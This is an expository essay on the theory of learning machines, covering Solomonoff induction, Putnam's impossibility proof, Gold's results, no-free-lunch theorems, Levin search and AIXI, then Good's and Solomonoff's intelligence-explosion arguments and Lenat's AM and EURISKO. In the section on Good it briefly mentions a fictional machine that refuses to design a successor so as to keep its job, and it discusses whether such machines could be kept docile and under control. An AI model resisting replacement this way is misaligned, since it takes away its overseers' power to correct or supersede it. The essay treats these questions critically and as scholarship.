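Take a universal machine that reads its program as a string of zeros and ones. A program p that is |p| digits long gets the weight 2^(−|p|), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each digit. The probability of a sequence x is the sum of these weights over every program whose output begins with x:

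M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The probability that the next digit is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101, and only two programs fit it. One is 8 digits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 14 digits long and prints 01 four times, then only ones. Their weights are 1/256 and 1/16,384, a ratio of 64 to 1, so the next digit is 0 with probability 64/65, or about 98.5%. The real theory counts all the programs that fit, and there are infinitely many of them.

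This was one of four models in the 1964 paper, which by Solomonoff's own account contained few rigorous results. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin supplied the rigour around 1970, and in 1978 Solomonoff proved how well the method predicts. Tom Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), gives a version of the proof. Suppose the digits come from a source whose probabilities some program can compute. At step t, let H_t be the gap between the source's true probabilities and the predicted ones, measured by taking the square roots of the probabilities, subtracting, squaring, and adding the results for 0 and 1. The expected total of these gaps, over all time, has a limit:

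H_1 + H_2 + H_3 + … ≤ ln(1/w)

Here w is the weight the predictor gives to the source, roughly 2^(−K) if the shortest program for the source has K digits. If K is 100, the total cannot exceed about 69. Predicting a 50% chance of a 1 when the true chance is 90% gives a gap of 0.21, so the expected number of errors that large is at most about 330, however long the sequence runs.

The result is simpler if the source has no randomness. When a 100-digit program generates the sequence, the predictor gives the correct next digit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times. Nobody can tell from the theorem when those times will come, and there could be a million of them if the source needs a million-digit program. But the predictor can learn every pattern that a program can generate, as a universal learner should.

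### The sequence that a predictor never learns

In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper appeared, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that a universal learning machine cannot exist. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to give a logical definition of how strongly any body of evidence supports a prediction. If Carnap succeeded, Putnam wrote, science could in principle "be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)".

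As Sterkenburg explains, Putnam set two conditions. The machine should eventually learn any pattern that a program can generate, and a program should be able to carry out the machine's method. For any predictor that meets the second condition, the proof builds a sequence on which the predictor fails the first. Each step of the construction runs the predictor and adds the digit to which it assigns the lower probability.

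For example, a simple predictor might estimate the chance that the next digit is 1 by adding one to the number of ones so far, then dividing by the number of digits so far plus two. When this estimate is one half, the builder of the sequence picks 1.

| Step | Digits so far | Predicted chance of a 1 | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
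| 5 | 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |

The sequence alternates for ever. A child would spot the pattern, but this predictor never assigns the correct digit a probability above one half. Adding a routine that detects alternation would let the predictor learn this sequence, but the same construction would then produce another that it fails to learn. A program can always generate such a sequence, because it needs only a copy of the predictor and a few lines that choose the opposite digit.

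The construction also works against a predictor that rewrites itself as it runs because, by Ashby's argument, the predictor's first version and its revision procedure together amount to a single fixed rule.

Putnam thought scientists escape the problem because they use the earliest proposed theory that still fits the data. If anybody ever proposes the true theory, this method will settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that the method depends on an outside supply of theories. No program can produce a supply that includes every computable pattern, and if the supply may come from outside, Carnap's machine could use one too. Turing had said in 1947 that a learning machine would need contact with people. Putnam's proof does not apply to a machine that keeps receiving ideas no program of its own could have generated, but nobody knows whether people can supply such ideas.

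Putnam's proof therefore shows that no single computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. It does not identify a sequence that every machine fails to learn, since any computable sequence can be built into some predictor. The proof also depends on a source that works against the predictor at every step. An opponent with a copy of the program could do this in a guessing game, but there is little reason to expect weather data to follow such a pattern.

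### Whether an uncomputable predictor counts

Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's proof no program can implement it. The obstacle is its sum over programs. Some run for a long time without printing anything, and Turing had shown that no general method can tell which of them will eventually print more digits.

A computer can still approach M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding a program's weight whenever its output begins with x. The total only rises, and it comes as close to M(x) as one likes. Mathematicians call such a quantity semi-computable. Levin found that some semi-computable measures of this kind are universal, meaning that they never fall below a fixed fraction of any other measure in the class. Putnam's construction does not work within this class, which raised the hope that Solomonoff's predictor was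 a universal learning machine in a slightly weaker sense.

Sterkenburg argues that the hope fails because a prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). Suppose that after an hour the computer's estimate of M(x1) is 0.02 and its estimate of M(x) is 0.04, which puts the chance of a 1 at 50%. After two hours the estimates are 0.02 and 0.08, so the chance drops to 25%. After three hours they are 0.07 and 0.10, and the chance is 70%. Neither estimate ever fell, but the prediction fell and then rose. It will settle eventually, but the user can never tell how far it is from its final value.

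Anyone who wants to use the predictor has to stop and act on its current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If every method whose estimates eventually settle counts as a legitimate predictor instead, the sequences to be learned must include those that such methods can generate, and the construction works again at this higher level. Sterkenburg shows that the same happens at every level above it.

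The theory's defenders also reply that a machine need not learn everything if it does as well as any other machine could. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind this. A predictor's loss is one bit when it gives the correct digit a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, three for 1/8 and so on. A combined predictor gives each member of a pool a starting weight, then increases the weights of those that predict well. On any sequence, its total loss exceeds that of any member by at most log2(1/w) bits, where w is that member's starting weight. With 1,024 predictors of equal weight, the excess is never more than 10 bits, even after a billion digits.

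An ordinary computer can do this with a finite pool of predictors, and Putnam's proof does not rule that out. But if the pool contains every computable predictor, the combination is no longer computable, so it is not one of the predictors it was supposed to match.

In 2009, according to his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff claimed that the incomputability of his method "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". People can build useful predictors by limiting how many programs the method considers and how long each one runs, but the guarantee applies only to the ideal method, without those limits.

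A program's length also depends on the universal machine that reads it, and one can design a machine on which a two-digit program prints the whole of *Hamlet*. Defenders point out that any universal machine can imitate any other with a translating program of fixed length, so the choice of machine matters less as the data grow. Sterkenburg answers that for a particular sequence the difference can be as large as one likes. He adds that any computable predictor would count as an approximation to Solomonoff's, given a suitable choice of universal machine and limits. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable predictor until somebody chooses the machine, and that choice determines which patterns count as simple.

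### Learning in the limit

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could achieve if it had unlimited time. In his setting, the learner receives data one piece at a time and guesses a rule after each piece. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always guesses the same correct rule, though it need not know when it has reached that point. Gold called this identification in the limit.

An obvious method is to list possible rules and always name the first one that fits the data so far. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Gordon Belot calls this learning by enumeration. If the true rule is 500th on the list, the data will eventually eliminate the false ones ahead of it, and the learner will name the true rule from then on. But a computer has to produce the list. No computer can list all the programs that go on printing digits for ever while leaving out those that get stuck, so this method cannot cover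 every computable sequence.

A machine can still learn a great many sequences. Suppose its list contains every program, but the machine cuts a program off and writes a 0 whenever the program takes more than n³ steps to produce its nth digit. Every program on the list then yields a complete sequence, and a learner using the list will identify every sequence that a program can generate at that speed. The learner itself runs more slowly than this, and the sequence that Putnam's construction produces to make it fail is not on the list.

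A learner can succeed on a set of sequences even when no computer can produce a list of working programs that covers them all. In one such set, each sequence begins with a coded copy of a program that generates the whole sequence, so the learner only has to read the program out. Belot reviews results of this kind from the 1970s. He also shows that a computable learner that updates probabilities can match any computable learner at predicting sequences, but in general cannot become highly confident of its predictions, however much data it receives.

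Gold's best-known result concerns languages, which he treated as sets of strings. Suppose every string is the letter a repeated some number of times. One possible language contains all these strings, and the others are finite: {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa} and so on. The teacher gives only examples from the language being taught, and may repeat them.

The teacher repeats "a" until the learner names the language {a}. Then the teacher alternates "a" and "aa" until the learner names {a, aa}, adds "aaa", and continues in the same way. If the learner never names the current finite language, it has failed to learn that language. If it names each one, the teacher eventually gives every string in the infinite language, and the learner keeps changing its answer for ever. So no learner, computable or not, can identify all of these finite languages and the infinite one from correct examples alone. The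 same reasoning applies to any collection that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one.

The difficulty disappears if the teacher also identifies strings that are not in the language. The learner can then assume the infinite language until the teacher rejects a string, and switch to the finite one that fits. Gold proved that a machine given such corrections can identify any language in a very large class, though not every language that some program can recognise. The result about correct examples assumes that the teacher may choose the worst possible order. James Horning showed in 1969 that a learner can identify certain grammars from correct sentences alone if the sentences arrive at random, with probabilities that the grammar determines.

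### Three cases left to guess

All these learners are allowed to wait indefinitely for more data, but a practical learner must generalise from a fixed number of examples to cases it has not seen. Tom Mitchell, an American computer scientist, argued in 1980 that it can do so only if it has an inductive bias, a basis other than the examples for preferring one generalisation to another.

Suppose each case consists of three yes-or-no facts, written as three binary digits. There are eight possible cases, and a rule gives each of them a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. The learner has seen five cases:

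- 000 gives 0
- 001 gives 0
- 010 gives 0
- 011 gives 1
- 100 gives 0

Eight rules fit all five examples, one for each way of assigning 0 or 1 to the remaining cases, 101, 110 and 111. For each of these three cases, four of the rules give 1 and four give 0. A learner with no bias has to treat the eight rules alike, so it can only memorise the examples and has no basis for predicting a case it has not seen. Even after two more examples, two rules would remain, one giving 1 for the last case and the other giving 0.

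Mitchell thought a learner could reasonably draw its bias from knowledge of the subject, the purpose of the learning, a preference for simple rules, or what it had learned before. He wanted researchers to make their programs' biases explicit and study them. DENDRAL's chemical rules and Samuel's choice of 38 features for his draughts program were both biases in this sense.

In 1996 David Wolpert, an American physicist and computer scientist, turned the point into a theorem about averages that became known as a no-free-lunch theorem. Two learners can fit all five examples but make different predictions for the remaining three cases. If one has learned the rule that the answer is 1 when at least two of the three digits are 1, it predicts 1, 1 and 1. If the other has learned the rule that the answer is 1 when the last two digits are both 1, it predicts 0, 0 and 1.

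| True answers for 101, 110 and 111 | First learner's score | Second learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other set of predictions would also average 1.5, the same as tossing a coin. So would a method that tests several learners on part of the data and picks the best one, because it also ends up making one set of predictions. For the same reason, a program that rewrites its own learning procedure gains nothing by doing so on the cases it has not seen, averaged over all possible targets.

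Wolpert and William Macready published a similar theorem about search in 1997. A search method tries candidates one after another and looks for a high score. All methods that never try the same candidate twice do equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of scores to candidates. For every assignment in which small changes to a good program lead to better ones, the average includes another in which they lead to worse ones. A searcher therefore needs the extra assumption Minsky had asked for, that good programs lie close to other good ones.

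### Problems in the real world

The no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible target, but real problems are not spread evenly. If the true rule in the example is "at least two of the three digits" half the time, and otherwise any of the eight rules with equal chance, the first learner averages 2.25 correct answers and the second 1.25. One learner can therefore be better than another on the problems people meet, even though both average the same score over all possible problems.

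Actual problems are probably unusual among all possible problems. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length has a description ten or more digits shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. If the world's data were an even sample of all possible data, programs that compress files would be almost useless, but they work on text, images, measurements and much else.

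Micah Goldblum and colleagues made this argument in 2024 and tested whether neural networks share the preference for simplicity. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models tend to generate simple sequences even before training, when their parameters are random. These results count against the common belief that the no-free-lunch theorem requires a specially designed learner for each kind of problem.

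In 2025 Chris Mingard and colleagues reported related evidence, which Sterkenburg discusses. They repeatedly set a network's parameters at random and recorded the rule it used to turn binary inputs into a binary answer. Simple rules appeared far more often than complicated ones. A rule's frequency fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K measures the rule's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its table of answers. The formula resembles Solomonoff's weights, and the researchers suggested that his theory might help explain why such networks generalise well.

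Sterkenburg finds the experiment interesting but doubts the suggestion. The researchers measured one type of network's preference for rules that one family of compression methods can shorten. He sees this as a particular inductive bias and a starting point for asking which kinds of data it suits. He thinks calling it an approximation to a universal preference for simplicity adds nothing, since any computable predictor favours sequences that are simple by some measure.

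He is right that the resemblance does not extend Solomonoff's guarantee to neural networks. But a bias can be particular in the mathematical sense and still suit almost everything people want a machine to learn, and neither Putnam's proof nor Wolpert's theorem rules this out. Experiments must determine how wide a range of real tasks one bias can serve, and Wilkes's generalised learner requires only that the range be wide enough.

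In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random programs on a universal machine, limited how long each could run, and trained neural networks to predict the output. Larger networks did better. This training exposes a network to an enormous variety of patterns, but only those that short, quick programs produce.

### The price of a universal search

The question so far has been whether the learner will find the right pattern, but Levin dealt with how long it might take. In 1973 he described a search method for any problem whose answers a computer can check, such as finding the factors of a large number.

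The method runs every program at once but gives shorter ones more time. In round k, each program p whose length |p| is at most k digits runs for 2^(k−|p|) steps, and the computer checks whatever it prints. If no answer passes, the next round doubles each program's time. A program that never stops uses up only its own share. The programs are written in a code where no program is the beginning of another, so the programs in round k run for at most 2^k steps in total.

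Suppose a program of 10 digits would find the answer, and the answer would pass the check, in 1,000 steps. It first gets enough time in round 20, when its share is 2^10 = 1,024 steps. All the rounds up to then take about 2.1 million steps at most. In general, if a program of length |p| solves the problem in T steps, the search takes at most about

4 × 2^|p| × T

steps. The searcher does not have to know which program it is, or even that one exists.

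For a given program, the multiplier 2^|p| does not grow when the factors to be found get larger, so in the terms mathematicians use to compare methods, Levin's search is as fast as the best program. But the multiplier is 1,024 for a 10-digit program, and for one of 100 digits it is about 10^30, the number of programs a blind search would have to go through. In 2002 Marcus Hutter described a method that reduces the multiplier to 5 by searching for proofs that one program does the same job as another and runs faster. The time spent looking for proofs does not depend on the size of the problem either, but it is so long that nobody can use the method on any problem of interest.

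These constants depend on the programming language, and a learner can change its language. Suppose a 100-digit program consists of two 40-digit routines and 20 digits that connect them. If the machine has already found both routines on easier problems and given each a 5-digit name, the program shrinks to 30 digits, and the multiplier falls from about 10^30 to about a billion. Solomonoff forecast in 1985 how AI research might speed up once machines took part in it, and during the 1980s he worked on schemes of this kind, with a teacher setting problems in order of difficulty. These schemes make precise the reuse that Turing had hoped for and Minsky had thought essential. But Levin's theorem guarantees only the slow search, and the saving depends on whether later problems use the same routines, which no theorem can guarantee for every set of problems.

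### AIXI and its reward

Solomonoff's predictor watches a sequence and does not act on it. Hutter's AIXI uses the same weights to choose actions. At each step AIXI performs an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It considers every program q that could be running its environment and that agrees with everything so far, and weights each by its length. It then follows the plan π with the largest value of

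Σ 2^(−|q|) × R(π, q)

where R(π, q) is the total reward the plan would earn, up to some fixed date, if q were the true environment.

Suppose two programs fit AIXI's past observations, and AIXI has one action left. In the first program, which is 5 digits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives none. In the second, which is 7 digits long, only the right button gives a reward, and that reward is 3. The programs' weights are 1/32 and 1/128, so AIXI treats the first as four times as likely, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left button and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI presses the left. If the reward in the second program were 5 instead, the probabilities would stay the same, but the right button's expected reward would rise to 1.0 and AIXI would press it.

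Hutter presented AIXI as the most intelligent agent possible, in the sense that it earns the most reward on average when environments are weighted in this way. The choice of universal machine matters even more here than in prediction, because a predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, but an agent never sees what would have followed the actions it avoided. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen machine can make AIXI expect almost no reward ever again if it departs from some arbitrary course of action. As long as that course keeps yielding a little reward, AIXI never tests this belief. Being best on average therefore doesn't guarantee that AIXI will do well in every environment, or even learn what each one is like.

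Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI is not computable. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to a length l, each running for at most t steps per action. Its computing time for each action is about t × 2^l, so, as with Levin's search, the time grows exponentially with program length.

Despite its generality, AIXI does not decide what counts as reward. If a teacher changes what earns reward from day to day, AIXI models the change as another pattern in its environment and still chooses the plan with the largest expected total reward.

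## From learning machines to the intelligence explosion, 1959–1985

A machine might learn to design computers. To do this well, it would not have to be a universal learner, since machine design is a single subject, but as it improved it could produce machines that were better at design. I. J. Good used this possibility to forecast runaway progress from learning machines.

### Good's early versions

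In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) traced his idea of an "explosive" development in science to a book review he wrote in 1951 and to *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, his 1959 report for IBM. He used "explosive" to mean far faster than any science had moved before.

In another 1959 article, on whether a machine could judge probabilities, he suggested that people would tend to credit a machine with judgement when it reached a decision whose logic its designers and programmers did not fully understand. He expected training by reward to produce such decisions. He also wondered when a machine should reward itself. For instance, if it sorts animals by the number of their legs and finds that the animals in each group also share a kind of skin, it has some reason to keep that way of sorting, because it did not use skin to form the groups.

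In the 1962 essay, Good took the main problem to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Medicine would then make giant strides every month. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

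Good also considered what might stop an intelligence explosion. A brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as some businesses and countries are too large to run well. Machines might also turn out to be extremely useful for finding information but uninspired at everything else. He thought it "odds on" that no such limit existed. One of the book's editors added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

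### The argument of 1965

The version that became famous is a single paragraph. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be far better at it than people are.
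3. It can therefore design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines can design better ones in turn, fast enough to cause an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The second step follows from the definition, but the third does not entirely follow. If people managed to build the machine, a much better designer can presumably build one at least as good. Building a better one depends on whether better designs exist and how long they take to find. The fourth step depends on the same conditions at every later stage, and Good simply wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The paragraph, which Gizmodo has called a "simple and elegant proof", proves its conclusion only if the reader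 already accepts that improvements will keep coming quickly.

Good had little more than a guess about cost to support the first step, building an ultraintelligent machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent. Later writers often start from a lower level of machine intelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that begins with human-level AI and leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

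Good's machine designs better successors, so it does not need to rewrite its own code. He discussed a machine that changes itself only in reply to a science-fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Such a machine, he wrote, could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. A machine with a fixed program could start the intelligence explosion if it were a good enough designer, so the stored program is less important to Good's argument than it was to Turing's.

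The proviso about docility is the weakest part of Good's argument. People would have to trust the machine before they could safely follow its advice on controlling it, so they would need some control already. The machines it designs would have to be docile too. Good did not explain how to make the first machine or its successors docile, though he thought it curious that so few people outside science fiction raised the matter.

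### The machine he had in mind

Most of Good's paper is about brains and memory. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, with an ordinary computer attached for formal calculation. He thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once, and suggested connecting them by tiny radio transmitters and receivers. He also thought it would have to handle ordinary language easily, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor.

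Good based the network on the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that the brain represents an idea by an assembly, a group of neurons that become active together. He added smaller groups, or subassemblies, that can stay active after the whole assembly has stopped and help bring related ideas to mind. He thought a machine should store meanings this way because storing sentences would be wasteful. If people can word every idea in 100 ways, one link between two ideas becomes 10,000 links between sentences.

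Good's machine would learn as a child does, partly through reward and punishment. Each connection would have a few possible strengths. Its strength would have a small chance of rising one step after a successful use, and a small chance of falling one step after a long time without use. Good wanted these chances to be small because the machine would otherwise change too quickly to be useful. If the chance of rising is one in 100, a connection needs 100 successes on average to move up one step, so a single lucky success usually changes nothing. In Turing's P-type machine, by contrast, a single pain signal could erase correct entries.

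Slow averaging of this kind does not solve the credit assignment problem that Minsky had described, and Good offered no experiment showing that his network would overcome it. He called the work speculative and gave no blueprint. He thought most of the struggle would be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape.

The general description has proved more accurate than the details. Today's language models are large neural networks running on highly parallel hardware, but they first learn to predict text, without a teacher who rewards them.

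Good estimated that simulating all the neurons in a person, at ten dollars each, would cost 100 billion dollars. To judge whether this was worth paying, he borrowed an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do enormous harm. Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but he also allows that it might make the human race redundant.

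He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did.

### Campaigne and Minsky

Howard Campaigne, who had repeated Friedberg's experiment in 1959, was using Good's argument before it appeared in print. *Time Is* (Campaigne, 1964), an unclassified US government paper that he read to a conference on 16 September 1964, lists a May 1963 draft by Good in its bibliography. The title comes from a legend in which the medieval friar Roger Bacon builds a talking brass head and sleeps through the only words it speaks.

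Campaigne went through Minsky's list of what a thinking machine must be able to do: search, recognise patterns, learn, plan and reason by induction. He thought researchers had given respectable demonstrations of everything except induction, which he also called jumping to conclusions. By learning he meant adapting, which was easy to show in simple cases but in its most general form would solve every problem. He wrote that if learning has no limit, it is, "as I. J. Good says", the last invention people will have to make, and he added in brackets, "why should it be limited?"

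Putnam had published one answer the year before, a proof that no learning machine can be universal. The proof counts against Campaigne's version, which assumed a learner without limits. It has little bearing on Good's, because Good needed only a machine much better than people at intellectual work, including designing machines.

Minsky made a similar forecast in *Scientific American* in September 1966. He wrote that once people had devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, a rapid evolutionary process would begin, in which the machine improved both itself and its model of itself. He found it hard to say how near this was. Unlike Good's machine, Minsky's program works on itself, so the forecast is closer to what people now call recursive self-improvement. But a program that can change itself doesn't necessarily have a genuine capacity to improve, and five years earlier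 Minsky had explained why programs like Friedberg's could change themselves for hours without making progress.

### How fast the gains must come

A simple equation shows what the fourth step of Good's argument assumes. Let C be a machine's capability, with a starting value of 1. If people do all the research and C grows by a constant percentage, its rate of growth is

dC/dt = kC

With k = 0.347 per year, C doubles every two years for ever. Now suppose that machines do the research, and that twice the capability means research at twice the speed. The growth rate is then multiplied by C again:

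dC/dt = kC²

The solution is C = 1/(1 − kt). Growth starts at the same rate as before, but the first doubling takes 1.44 years and each later one takes half as long as the last. C therefore becomes infinite after about 2.9 years. No real machine can reach an infinite C, so the equation must fail before then.

The infinite result assumes that each gain is no harder to find than the last. If improvements get harder to find as C rises, the growth rate must be divided by their difficulty. The table compares several possibilities, all with the same starting rate.

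| How the difficulty of further gains rises | Growth rate | C after 2 years | C after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| not at all | kC² | 3.3 | infinite after 2.9 years |
| with the square root of C | kC^1.5 | 2.3 | infinite after 5.8 years |
| in proportion to C | kC | 2.0 | 32 |
| with the square of C | k | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| with the cube of C | k/C | 1.5 | 2.8 |

If the difficulty of the remaining problems rises more slowly than C, the infinity is only postponed. If it rises in proportion to C, the infinity disappears and growth is exponential. If it rises faster than C, progress slows down even though better and better machines are doing the research.

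Good's argument did not require capability to become infinite. Capability that doubles every two years would also leave people far behind, though later and with more warning. But "explosion" would be the wrong word for growth under the difficulties in the last two rows.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Good had not estimated the rate of his intelligence explosion. Solomonoff (1985) did, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, using a model of computer science itself. He set out a series of milestones, beginning with a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take one to 50 years. He expected machines that could usefully work on improving themselves, and machines that could read almost any English text, within five or ten years of that theory. A machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in several fields would follow a few years later. About ten years after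 that, people could have 10,000 copies of it, which together would be about as capable as the whole community of computer scientists.

His equations describe what happens next. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on artificial scientists, measured so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the entire human community in a year at the starting price. Then

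dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation turns money into artificial scientists. In the second, the percentage growth of x is proportional to the number of scientists working on it. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years, which was the trend at the time. A community twice as large would do it in two. Together the equations give

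dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² makes the community infinite after a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff gave this time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so spending a hundred times less makes the wait less than five times as long. An exact solution makes each of these times about a tenth of a year shorter.

Ray Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. At that price, ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars, but he projected that the total would fall to 100 million dollars over 40 years. Spending ten million dollars a year after those 40 years would be a tenth of that total (R = 0.1), which puts what he called the "infinity point" around 2036, about 51 years after he wrote.

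Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Past price declines had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and for technologies not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

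That hundredfold growth comes very late in the model. With R = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold, then grows from 10 to 100 times its original size in about a year. During that year, computing has to become 100 times cheaper, which would have taken about 27 years at the 1985 rate. The new hardware would also have to be designed, built and installed within the year, however quickly the artificial scientists could think. Solomonoff's cautious figure therefore depends on the stretch of growth that his own warning gives the most reason to doubt.

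If research has diminishing returns, so that each halving of the cost takes twice as much research as the one before, the second equation becomes d(ln x)/dt = Ac/x. The community is then less than four times its original size after 11 years, and it keeps doubling about every five years but never becomes infinite.

The model also assumes that more computing power produces more science. Solomonoff thought this might even be too cautious, because the parts of one large machine can share their work much more fully than two people can by talking. Campaigne had given a reason to doubt the assumption in 1964 when, like Minsky, he pointed out that no machine could be fast enough to search the whole of chess, so speed by itself "will not do much". Extra computers help if they run a method that already works, and Solomonoff's model assumes such a method because it begins with machines that can do the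 work of computer scientists.

He compared the effect on society to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and the rest of a century's discoveries in one year. He proposed that the machines explain each technology to people, who he thought would be foolish to use anything they could not understand. Like Good, he relied on the machines to help people deal with the consequences of building them.

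### The evidence from learning programs

Experiments of the period gave some support to the early steps of Good's argument. Samuel's draughts program showed that a machine can surpass the person who wrote it, though only in one game. Campaigne's list of demonstrations included a 1959 program that designed motors, so machines could already do some design. None of the programs on his list designed a better computer or learning program.

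On the fourth step, the few available results suggested diminishing returns. Samuel's rote learning needed far more memory for any further gain, and in Campaigne's experiments a second task looked likely to take far longer than the first. But these were crude methods on small machines, so the results are weak evidence about the returns for a machine that could do research. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research came only decades later.

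The most direct test was to have a program improve the way it worked. Solomonoff reported that Newell and Simon had tried this with the General Problem Solver, without success. EURISKO, a newer program by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat, did well in several fields, but Lenat had not been able to get it to devise good heuristics for itself. He was optimistic and still working on it.

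## Lenat's programs that rewrote their own rules, 1976–1984

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO grew out of AM, a program he wrote for his doctorate at Stanford and finished in 1976. AM looked for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics. It had some simple concepts about sets and many heuristics for deciding what to look at next, but no problem to solve and no teacher to mark its answers. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM "seemed to bring the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

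### From sets to prime numbers

AM stored each concept as a frame, a record with named slots. The slots in the frame for set union included its definition, examples, generalisations and worth, a number that reflected how promising the concept looked. AM kept an agenda of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and rated each task by the reasons for doing it. It took the task with the highest rating and ran the heuristics relevant to it. These might fill in a slot, add tasks to the agenda or create a new concept, whose mostly empty slots then led to more tasks. A person watched AM run, but Lenat wrote in a 1977 paper that the user seldom typed anything.

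One of AM's chains of discoveries began with a recursive definition of equality: two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of each list is equal. Few of the pairs AM tried were equal, so it searched for a more general definition and dropped the condition about first items. The new definition tests only whether the two lists run out at the same time, so it matches (a, b, c) with (x, y, z), which have the same length but are unequal under the old definition.

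AM then searched for a standard form that would make any two collections of the same length identical. Replacing every item with the same symbol does this, and turns both examples into (T, T, T). These standard collections are in effect the whole numbers. Joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) is addition, and replacing each T in one collection with a copy of the other is multiplication. Running multiplication backwards gives a number's divisors.

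One of AM's heuristics was to look at the cases where an operation gives extreme results, so AM collected the numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with two are the primes, and those with three, such as 4, 9 and 25, are the squares of primes. AM later conjectured that every number is a product of primes in only one way. It could not prove this and relied on examples.

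In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat attached little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic because he had given the program the concept of a bag, a collection in which the same item can appear more than once. Bags are the natural way to represent numbers one wants to add or multiply.

### Heuristics as a subject of study

AM produced fewer good ideas the longer it ran. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown wrote that AM was apparently limited by its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. For example, AM could define a prime number, but it could not write a rule for using primes to test a conjecture. When its concepts moved on to arithmetic, it was still using the heuristics Lenat had written before it started.

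Lenat thought the remedy would be easy. AM could explore sets and numbers, so he expected that it could also explore heuristics if someone added them as another subject. He conceived EURISKO in 1976 to do this, and it took about six years to work reasonably well.

EURISKO represents each heuristic as a frame, the same structure it uses for other concepts. The frame has a worth, a record of the heuristic's successes and failures, and slots for its conditions and actions. Heuristics that modify concepts can therefore also modify heuristics, including those that modify heuristics.

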